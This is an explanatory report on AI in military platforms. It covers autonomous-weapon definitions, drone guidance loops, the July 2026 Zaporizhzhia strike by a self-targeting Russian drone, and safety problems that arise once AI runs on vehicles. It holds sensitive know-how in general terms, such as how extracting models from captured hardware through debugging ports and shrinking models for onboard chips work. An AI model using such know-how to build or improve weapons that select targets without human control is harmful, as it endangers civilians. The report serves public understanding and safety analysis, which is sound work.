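# Superhuman AI on military vehicles and weapons: what changes for safety

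## What are physical AI, autonomous weapons and superhuman performance?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the world and acts on it through a machine such as a drone, a boat, a ground vehicle or a robot. Armed forces use it to steer vehicles, to pick out objects in camera images and, in some weapons, to choose what to strike. Its output is movement, whereas a chatbot produces text that usually affects the world only when a person acts on it. Engineers call the machine that carries the sensors, computers and sometimes weapons a *platform*.

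The terms in this field are new and loosely used. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists four names that companies use for much the same thing, including "embodied AI". When people do separate the terms, embodied AI covers only systems with a body, while physical AI also includes software that only reasons about physical things. This difference hardly matters for weapons. However, the main international robotics association does not count drones or self-driving cars as robots, so its statistics leave out most of the machines that concern an army.

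### The loop inside a small drone

For example, a crew might use a fixed-wing drone to find a certain type of army truck along a road. The drone has a two-metre wingspan, an electric motor and a camera under the nose. From launch to landing, its computers repeat a cycle of sensing, estimating the situation, planning and acting.

For sensing, a satellite receiver gives the position a few times a second, gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration hundreds of times a second, a pressure tube measures the airspeed, and a camera takes perhaps thirty images a second.

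None of these readings is good enough alone. Gyroscopes drift, and satellite signals jump about or, under jamming, vanish. So the software merges them into one estimate. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the aircraft ought to be from its last known motion and then corrects the prediction by part of the gap to the new measurement. In its simplest form:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

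K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the sensor is more trustworthy than the prediction. The software separately estimates what is outside the aircraft. For each shape on the road, it outputs a box, a label such as "truck" and a score such as 0.87.

Planning turns these estimates into a course, such as following the road, circling for a second look, or heading home while the battery lasts. The autopilot then converts the course into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. The drone banks, the camera's view shifts, and the cycle starts over with new readings. Because every action changes the next input, errors can compound. For example, a wrong position estimate leads to a wrong turn, which puts the camera over a different road with different trucks on it.

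If the drone carries a warhead, the same chain can end in an explosion. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, describes such weapons as combining sensors that collect data, algorithms that compare the data with stored target profiles, and actuators that apply force, with no person evaluating the data before the weapon acts.

Much of this cycle is old. Autopilots held heading and height before the Second World War. Homing missiles have long steered by a rule called proportional navigation:

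a = N × V × (rate at which the line of sight turns)

Here a is the missile's sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which it closes on the target, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the distance shrinks while the direction to the target stays the same, the two will collide, so the missile only has to keep that direction from changing. The rule does not require an image of the target. Older weapons recognized targets just as simply, by a hot spot against a cold sky, a radar pulse on a listed frequency, or the magnetic field of a hull.

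Recognition is the task that neural networks have changed most. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned on examples during training. To teach a network to recognise trucks, engineers train it on thousands of labelled images until its outputs match the labels, so they no longer have to write down what a truck looks like. Networks can also work out a drone's position by matching the ground below with stored maps, which helps when jamming blocks satellite signals. Some compute steering commands directly, after long training in simulation. Most small drones still stabilise themselves with handwritten rules, so a single aircraft often combines rules and networks. This matters for safety because an engineer can read a rule and work out where it fails, but nobody can tell from a few million parameters how a network will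 classify a truck under camouflage netting.

### Superhuman at what, and on which computer?

*Superhuman* means better than the best people at a stated task. A network that flies a racing drone through a series of gates faster than the human champions is superhuman at racing on that kind of course. Its speed is not evidence that it could tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, because a racing network has no output for that question. A record lap also does not show how often the drone hits a gate in its worst runs, because peak performance and worst-case performance are separate measurements.

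Broadly superhuman ability would mean outperforming the best people at nearly every task that requires thought. Robots are a long way from doing the same at physical tasks. VerWey reports that humanoid robots in 2026 can finish half marathons but have trouble navigating a street on their own, and that robots still do best at the single tasks they were designed for.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. It and the truck detector on the drone are both called AI but have little else in common. Developers train the largest models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. VerWey explains that a robot or drone has to run its software on a small, energy-efficient processor, within tight power and heat limits and fast enough for the control loop. A detector that fits may have a few million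 parameters. The drone could consult a frontier model in a data centre only over a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. In a news story about "AI" directing an attack, the term may therefore refer to a small network in the weapon or a very large model at headquarters that summarises intelligence and ranks targets.

A vision-language-action model, which falls between the two, takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction and converts both into numbers. A single network, usually one already trained on pictures and text, processes these numbers together. Further training on recordings of robots at work teaches the network to output movements, such as how far to shift a gripper or turn a wheel. After each movement, the network receives a new image and computes the next movement. According to VerWey, Alphabet built some of the earliest well-funded examples. Most of the work so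 far concerns robots that handle objects.

### When a weapon counts as autonomous

None of the terms so far settles whether a weapon is autonomous. That depends on who or what picks the target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives one of the two most widely cited definitions of autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that, after a person has switched them on, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". To engage means to apply force. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a *target profile*, a stored and generalised description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or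 when, or where. Weapons without AI can meet this definition, including land mines whose target profile is only the weight on a pressure plate.

The other definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which also requires review and testing. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changed. The definition may change again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that.

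Similar wording has not led to a shared understanding. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) still complained that no one agrees on what the term means. Much of the confusion comes from three related arrangements.

Remote piloting is the simplest case. A person flies the aircraft over a radio link and fires its weapons. The pilot may be a continent away but still picks the target.

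*Terminal guidance* is software that steers a weapon onto a target a person has already chosen, usually in the last seconds of flight. For example, a drone operator marks one truck on the video screen, and the software follows it to impact even if the radio link fails. Both definitions exclude terminal guidance. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. So if the operator instead draws a box on a map and sets the drone to attack any truck of a given type inside it, the weapon becomes autonomous. Changing the software or a setting is enough to make this switch, and the airframe, the camera and even the neural network can stay the same.

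Some missiles are hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous because they find their target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. The classification therefore depends as much on how people use the missile as on how it works.

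*Decision support* is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the attack to people. The ICRC treats it as a separate subject with its own risks. A person who approves a list of targets has formally selected them, even if they spent little time on each name.

### Autonomy before modern AI

Weapons that fit both definitions have been in service for decades. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down incoming missiles, since around 1980. In automatic mode, its radar measures the speed and course of approaching objects, a computer checks these against preset criteria, and the gun fires at any object that meets them. The radar also tracks the outgoing shells so that the computer can correct the aim. The process is automated because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds. Active protection systems on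 tanks do a similar job against rockets.

Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a *loitering munition*, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Its seeker picks up radar signals and compares them with a stored list of enemy types. The crew chooses the area and the type of radar, but which particular radar the Harpy destroys depends on which ones are switched on.

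Simple handwritten rules were enough for these weapons because a radar or a fast missile gives off a signature that few civilian objects share. According to the ICRC, militaries also restrict how they use autonomous weapons, typically limiting them to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC sees these restrictions loosening as militaries add AI to targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

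### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Public debate sorts weapons by different labels, which are useful but do not match either definition. With a human *in the loop*, a person has to initiate each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans *out of the loop*, nobody intervenes after activation.

| Weapon | Usual label | Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous for the ICRC? |
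|---|---|---|---|
| Missile locked onto a chosen ship before launch | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode | On the loop | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Yes |
| Land mine | Out of the loop | Not covered | Yes |

They also carry no legal force. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, and that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the department's policy. The revised directive does not contain it either. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might meet by choosing the place, time and type of target before launch.

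The labels also don't specify which decisions they cover. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports on a revision of American targeting doctrine. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" and describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, depending on which decisions count as critical.

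### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) binds the people who use a weapon, whatever the weapon is called. Three of its rules often come up in disputes over autonomous weapons.

*Distinction*: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.

*Proportionality*: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.

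The principle of *precautions* requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, or calling off the attack when the facts change.

A person can gain or lose protection from attack within seconds. Civilians lose it while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it once they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

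All three rules call for a judgement about a particular situation, and with an autonomous weapon that judgement has to be made earlier. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, when a person makes the last decision. On that reading, before activating the weapon, a commander must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

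How hard it is for an autonomous weapon to identify a lawful target depends largely on the target. A warship is a military objective by its nature and remains one from the weapon's launch to impact. A civilian truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and it has the same outline as a truck of the same model carrying civilians.

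## How far does AI already control military vehicles and weapons?

AI steers machines better than the best people in a few tasks, though most of the evidence comes from sport and test flights. The software in weapons at the front is usually much simpler. Armies want this simpler software because it is cheap and lets drones keep flying when the enemy jams their radio link.

### Racing drones and an AI-flown fighter

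In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2023), Kaufmann and colleagues raced a self-flying quadcopter called Swift against three human champions. The course had seven square gates in a space about 30 metres on a side. In each race, two drones started together, and the first to complete three laps through the gates in order won. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human.

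Swift used two neural networks. The first found the gates in the camera image, and a Kalman filter combined its output with motion-sensor data to estimate where the drone was. The second turned that estimate into thrust and turning commands. It had learned to do this by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it gained points in a simulator for progress towards the next gate and lost them for crashing. Because a simulator never matches a real drone exactly, the researchers also recorded real flights, measured the mismatch and retrained the second network with the mismatch added to the simulator. All the software ran on the drone's onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson TX2, which is an older relative of the computer that Ukrainian investigators later found in Russian drones.

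Conditions favored Swift because the gates stood where they had in training, the lighting changed little, and nobody tried to jam or deceive the drone. Even so, it lost ten races, four of them by hitting its opponent and four by hitting a gate. Although Swift was the fastest racer on the course, it crashed out of about a third of its races, which is tolerable in a sport where the damage is usually a broken propeller.

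Later racing drones performed better with simpler systems. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi using a single forward-facing camera. Its neural network sent commands directly to the motors, without a handwritten controller in between. But this was also a race through known gates, and the drone didn't have to identify anything else.

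Air combat followed a similar course, though it ended with weaker evidence. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a simulator contest in which software from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The simulated jets carried only guns, and the software received the exact position and speed of its opponent, which a pilot has to judge by eye and radar. It also scored many of its hits in head-on passes that safety rules forbid pilots to practise because of the risk of collision.

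DARPA and the US Air Force then tested the idea on a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 rebuilt so that experimental software can fly it. AI software first flew it in December 2022. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights, and in September 2023 the jet manoeuvred against an F-16 with a human pilot, at times within 600 metres of it. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch to take over, and DARPA reported that they did not need it during the dogfights. Neither aircraft fired a weapon. DARPA has not said who won, so the flights are evidence that a neural network can fly a fighter close to another aircraft within safety rules, but not that it flies one better than a good pilot.

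### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best-documented use of a self-targeting drone in war involved a far cheaper aircraft. *The New York Times* published an investigation of it on 24 August 2026, which Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* retells in detail. On 6 July, Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had no radio link to their operators. As one approached, its software chose a target, most likely the propane tanks its makers had trained it to recognise. Instead of reaching it, the drone flew into the side of an apartment block, and the blast injured people who had taken cover there. Three of them died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Outlook India's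 *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that the first official count was two dead and nine injured.

The aircraft was a Molniya, a drone that Russia builds in large numbers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site, explains how investigators think the system works. Before launch, an operator programs a flight to a set location and loads images of the terrain, which the drone uses to stay on course. Near the destination, the software searches for objects of a kind it was trained to recognise and selects one as the final target. The system runs on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that Nvidia sells for robotics and student projects at prices from $249.

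Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. They found cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and their colleagues had detected no radio signals from the group in flight. The lack of antennas and signals alone would prove little because, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without antennas could simply be following a programmed route. Germany's V-1 flying bombs crossed the Channel that way in 1944.

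The contents of the computer are much stronger evidence. The module was not encrypted, so the specialists could view the stored terrain images and read code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack. A drone flying a fixed route to fixed coordinates would not need such a list. Nvidia also confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, though this only identifies the hardware.

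The evidence has gaps, however. Every examiner worked for or with one side of the war, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting. The two drones the reporters saw themselves came from other attacks, in which they had failed to explode. Meduza observes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, although Ukrainian officials say they read its module too. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, is widely quoted as calling the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, but in Rzeczpospolita's version she says this is so only if the findings hold up. It seems almost certain that Russia is testing drones of this kind, and the drone of 6 July was probably one of them. Its target, the propane tanks, is inferred from the code and the location, since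 the drone never reached them.

Bondar's "first" is also narrower than many headlines suggested, because it covers only civilians killed by Russian drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting drones in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drones in those tests targeted fuel stores and military equipment. Nobody has reported deaths from the tests.

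The Molniya was an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross's definition. The Pentagon's definition is harder to apply, because a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one chosen petrol station are a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous. People picked the place to within perhaps a hundred metres, and software made the final choice. A drone that searched a whole district for trucks would leave much more to software. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system to the newspaper as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

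The deaths occurred because the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. This differs from the usual fear that such weapons will mistake a civilian for a soldier, and the drone's recognition software may have worked as its makers intended. Swift's successors can fly past large obstacles at racing speed, but on a course they know. Humans chose to attack a petrol station in a city.

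Ukraine is treating the threat as real and likely to continue. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Ukrainian investigators have now found Nvidia's Jetson Orin module in four families of Russian weapons. The earliest is the V2U, a small attack drone used in combat since February 2025. The others are a version of the long-range Shahed drone, the S-71M cruise missile and the Molniya. US export controls cover the large AI chips used in data centres but not this module. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers there can get it from resellers.

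### Routine guidance in the last seconds

Most AI-assisted strikes in this war rely on terminal guidance after an operator chooses the target. Hindustan Times reports that both armies now use this guidance routinely.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in September 2026, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year and that units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets. The ministry gives no starting number for the rise, so it is unclear what share of all strikes use AI guidance. It says that a human still makes the decision to strike.

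The same announcement describes a test of seven manufacturers' guidance modules on drones able to carry at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Two hits in three attempts were enough to pass, and six of the seven companies passed. This shows that the technique has spread well beyond one supplier. The result is weaker evidence of reliability, because a module that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time. The test did not measure whether the drone could tell an enemy vehicle from a civilian one, which remains the operator's job.

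The technology has spread quickly because it is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with its own camera that bolts on to another firm's drone and costs from $150. The company says the module makes a hit two to five times as likely and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of the drone, but nobody else has confirmed these figures. If they are even roughly right, an army that loses most of its drones to jamming saves money by fitting a module to every one. With newer Ukrainian interceptors, too, the operator selects an incoming Shahed and gives the order to engage, and the software flies the rest of the way.

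Descriptions of some other weapons don't make clear whether a person or the software chooses the target. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months. The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres and an optical system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement". That description could apply equally well to a weapon that follows a target somebody has marked or to one that finds its own. A steady video link is difficult to keep at that distance, which makes it more tempting to let the software choose. Firstpost, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a 2025 case in which three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike with one another. Such coordination takes the timing decision away from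 the operator but doesn't change who chooses the target.

### Do frontier models direct armed vehicles?

All the software so far is narrow, but in early 2026 a few companies began connecting large general-purpose models to vehicles that carry explosives.

In February 2026, *Wired* described the most direct attempt to have AI control military vehicles and weapons. Scout AI, a Californian start-up, gave its system a written order to send a ground vehicle to a checkpoint and destroy a truck with drones. A model with more than 100 billion parameters broke the order into tasks and passed them to smaller models, of about 10 billion parameters each, aboard the vehicle and the drones. The smaller models then instructed the ordinary software that steers the vehicle and flies the drones. A drone found the truck and blew it up.

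This was a demonstration by a company with a product to sell. The order described the truck and roughly where it stood, so a person had chosen the target and the models had to find it and organise the attack. No enemy jammed the links and, as far as the published account shows, no similar trucks with civilians in them were parked nearby. Scout AI had adapted the large model from one with openly available weights, so a company can use a language model to direct armed vehicles without the consent of a leading AI laboratory.

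In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest with a $100 million prize fund for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Bloomberg reported in February that SpaceX and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were competing, and that other bidders planned to use OpenAI's technology. According to that report, OpenAI's technology would turn spoken orders into digital instructions, but would not fly the drones or choose targets. For example, a commander might say "search the far side of the ridge", and the language model would convert this into coordinates and a task. Conventional planning software would then divide the area among the drones. Even though the model would not fly the drones, if it picked the wrong ridge, the whole swarm would go there. These companies were bidding in a contest, which is a stage before a contract and well before a weapon enters service.

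Large models have gone further at headquarters. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 calls for AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, places the same phrase under battle management and decision support, the kind of work that the Maven targeting system already does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to allow the Pentagon two uses, one of which was fully autonomous weapons.

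A frontier model is still unlikely to run on board a small drone because of the physical limits VerWey describes on power, heat and speed. Scout AI's layered design avoids this problem by running the large model on a bigger computer and smaller models on the vehicles, but the vehicles then depend on a radio link again, at least for new orders.

### Has any weapon run the whole chain alone?

The monitoring group Autonomous Weapons Watch concluded that as of August 2026 no weapon in routine operational use acted fully autonomously from first detection to strike. *ООН предупреди за оръжия, които могат да убиват без човешка намеса* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, reports this finding and a second one, that detection, classification, tracking, target ranking, route planning and strike recommendations are all becoming more automated, while people formally stay at certain points in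 the chain. CSIS agrees that nobody has fielded a drone whose onboard software handles the whole process. It thinks Russia has come closest, with the V2U.

Taken literally, the finding is wrong by about 45 years. The Phalanx gun needs no operator input during an engagement and checks whether it has destroyed the target, according to a University of Exeter working paper (Sari 2026). The Harpy also automates every stage and can loiter for up to nine hours, according to CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, though it cannot learn or change the rules of its mission.

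The finding makes sense if it concerns weapons that use modern AI to search for ordinary battlefield targets, such as vehicles, buildings and people. For those weapons, it fits the rest of the evidence, except possibly the V2U. *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, says that the V2U finds and selects its own targets and that Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025. Tom's Hardware describes its use as months of trials, but most people would say that a weapon an army has been trying out in combat for a year and a half is close to routine use. Whether its use counts as trials or routine may depend on how often Russian crews switch the targeting software on, which outsiders cannot count.

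The premise of superhuman AI on military platforms is only partly true. The machines that have beaten human champions carry no weapons, and nobody has shown that the machines that select targets in Ukraine recognise them better than a person watching the same video. The advantage of the machines in Ukraine is that they keep working after the link to their operator fails.

### What armed forces are ordering

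On 17 June 2026, the US Air Force put two uncrewed jets into production, the General Atomics YFQ-42A and the Anduril YFQ-44A, which will fly alongside crewed fighters. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade at about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35. The Air Force calls the jets semi-autonomous, and they are the closest it has come to buying a successor to the X-62A. Hindustan Times reports that the Air Force buys the autonomy software separately from the aircraft, and that the YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' programs in mid-flight. The first two jets had reached a base in Nevada for experiments by late September. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave one of the jets general tactical directions, and its software worked out how to fly.

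In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and aims a firearm at them automatically, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). The selection alone does not show how many units will carry the Bullfrog or how much of the work they will let it do.

The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command is the largest organisational sign of demand. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a single headquarters, led by a four-star officer, that would bring together the drone programmes now scattered across the American services. Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule, dated 30 November, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planning team, called Project Agincourt, is to settle career fields for robotics specialists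 by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the year, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to have a first working capability by 1 October 2027.

A new command of this rank needs a law from Congress. The memo says that if Congress doesn't pass one, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities, so the Pentagon evidently intends to go ahead in some form. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons and to win "the cost exchange" by spending less on each weapon than the enemy loses to it. This mission is about quantity and has little to do with the quality of the AI. The two are still connected, because no army has enough trained pilots to fly tens of thousands of drones one by one.

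China calls its military AI programme "intelligentisation". In January 2026, state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones. A researcher at a Chinese military university said the drones could plan their own flight paths when jammed. Nobody outside China has verified this. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* lists rifle-carrying robot dogs and uncrewed combat vehicles among other Chinese projects and reports that some have appeared in military exercises. These are demonstrations, and television footage is weak evidence of how such machines behave when the operator loses contact. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons with AI must remain under human control. No one person could watch 200 video feeds, so a soldier might meet that requirement by setting the area and type of target for the whole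 swarm.

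## What changes when AI moves from software to a physical platform?

A soldier who loses contact with 200 drones can do much less about a fault than an engineer whose program malfunctions on a server. The engineer can stop the program, restore the data from a backup, read the log to find the cause and send every user a corrected version. AI companies depend on these remedies because they cannot find every fault before release. The argument for treating armed machines as a separate safety problem is that each remedy works less well, or not at all, once the software runs on a vehicle.

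Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that many of the risks of physical AI are extensions of those AI already poses on a screen, while others arise only when software acts in the physical world. They write mainly about civilian machines, and several of the differences between on-screen and physical AI are larger in war.

### No undo, and often no safe way to stop

Software companies often release a product to a few users first and withdraw it if problems appear. This works when early faults do little lasting damage, such as deleting a file that can be restored from a backup, but a drone's early faults can kill people. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the safety of AI in machines, treats resisting faults and recovering from them as separate requirements because physical actions are usually irreversible.

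Anduril, an American maker of drones and autonomy software, has defended its crashes and failed tests as trial and error, according to Semafor. That defence is fair on an empty test range, where a failure only breaks a machine, but not for a weapon in service, where the first serious fault may cause a strike on the wrong building.

An off switch is also a weaker safeguard on a physical platform. A halted program usually does nothing further, but a quadcopter that loses power at 100 metres hits the ground a few seconds later, along with any warhead it carries. A fixed-wing aircraft can glide or circle, but it has to keep moving to stay up, so circling only delays the need for a place to come down until the battery runs low.

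Cars and boats can stop, though not always safely. A stop that protects the passengers of one car on a quiet street can put them at risk on an elevated road, as happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped there, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. There were minor collisions, and police reported no injuries.

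The US Navy has had the same trouble at sea. In May 2025 it tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* retells it. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Two months later, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. A second boat struck its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported the crash in August 2025, based on videos of it.

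### Out of reach of the developer

Companies that run their models in the cloud, on data-centre computers that customers reach over a network, can see how people use them and intervene. OpenAI relied heavily on this when it agreed to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists cloud-only deployment, classifiers (programs that check whether a use breaks the rules) that the company runs and updates itself, and security-cleared staff who stay involved. OpenAI argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons under this contract because such weapons "would require edge deployment", or running the model on the device.

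A model that runs in the cloud could still pick a target and send the coordinates to a drone that flies the rest of the way alone. The classifiers might catch the order, but they couldn't check the strike itself. But OpenAI is right that its safeguards need a connection, because without one nobody can monitor the outputs of a model on a drone, replace a faulty version or call the aircraft back.

Enemy jamming can cut the link to a weapon, and commanders may order radio silence because a transmitter gives away its position. The Zaporizhzhia drones never had a link. Without one, operators can't recall the weapon. Gunners can't recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two at a place they chose. A Harpy can circle long enough for an ambulance to park beside its target radar before it attacks.

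Onboard computers weaken another safeguard, the evaluation of a model before release. The memory that a model's parameters take up is easy to work out:

gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 100 billion parameters, about the size of Scout AI's largest, needs 200 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The $249 version of the Jetson Orin has 8 gigabytes. Engineers can round each parameter to 4 bits, which shrinks the model to 50 gigabytes, but that is still far too large. A model with 10 billion parameters, rounded the same way, would take 5 gigabytes and leave little room for camera images and other software. Alternatively, engineers can train a small model to imitate a large one.

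Either way, the model on the aircraft differs from the one the developer evaluated. Its average score may hardly change even if it behaves differently in rare situations, where the worst errors tend to occur. The obvious but expensive remedy is to test the shrunken model on the computer that will run it. It is harder to determine how much testing would be enough.

A lost drone also gives the enemy a copy of its software. A company that sells access to a model over a network can keep the model's parameters secret, limit the number of queries and close the account of anyone who probes for weaknesses. These measures don't protect software on a drone that the enemy has recovered. DroneXL (2025) published a photograph of the remains of an Anduril Altius-600M, an American loitering munition, recovered in Ukraine, but the photograph alone doesn't show that anyone learned anything from the wreck.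 The Zaporizhzhia investigation is better evidence because specialists read the software.

Feng and colleagues describe attacks that are possible with physical access to the hardware. Circuit boards often have debugging ports for maintenance, and an intruder can use an unlocked port to halt the processor and read its memory. Locked ports and encryption make this harder, though attackers can sometimes infer an encryption key from physical measurements of the chip. Once the enemy has a working copy of the AI, they can test disguises on it for as long as they like without the developer noticing. Capture also benefits outsiders, who would know very little about how Russia's drones choose targets if no wrecks had been recovered.

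### How a small error reaches the engine

A chatbot receives exactly the words its user typed, but a drone has to work from imperfect sensor data. Its camera may show a blurred truck half hidden by a wall, its position reading may be several metres off, and the tube that measures its speed can ice up. Many AI safeguards check text for forbidden requests. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, and that a text filter cannot determine whether a vehicle is physically able to do what the model proposes. They want developers to also check each planned action against the limits of the machine and its surroundings.

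Their survey divides such a machine into four layers. The physical layer holds the sensors and the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement). The middleware above it carries messages between the programs on board. The next layer contains the models that recognise objects and plan actions, and the top layer consists of remote services that supply data and updates. An error in any layer can spread to the actuators.

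When fog hides the edge of an obstacle from the camera, the detector reports a clear path, the planner computes a sensible course for a clear path, and the motors follow it precisely. Every program after the camera has worked correctly. Glare, dirt on a lens and slow drift in a sensor's calibration can have the same effect, without any enemy action.

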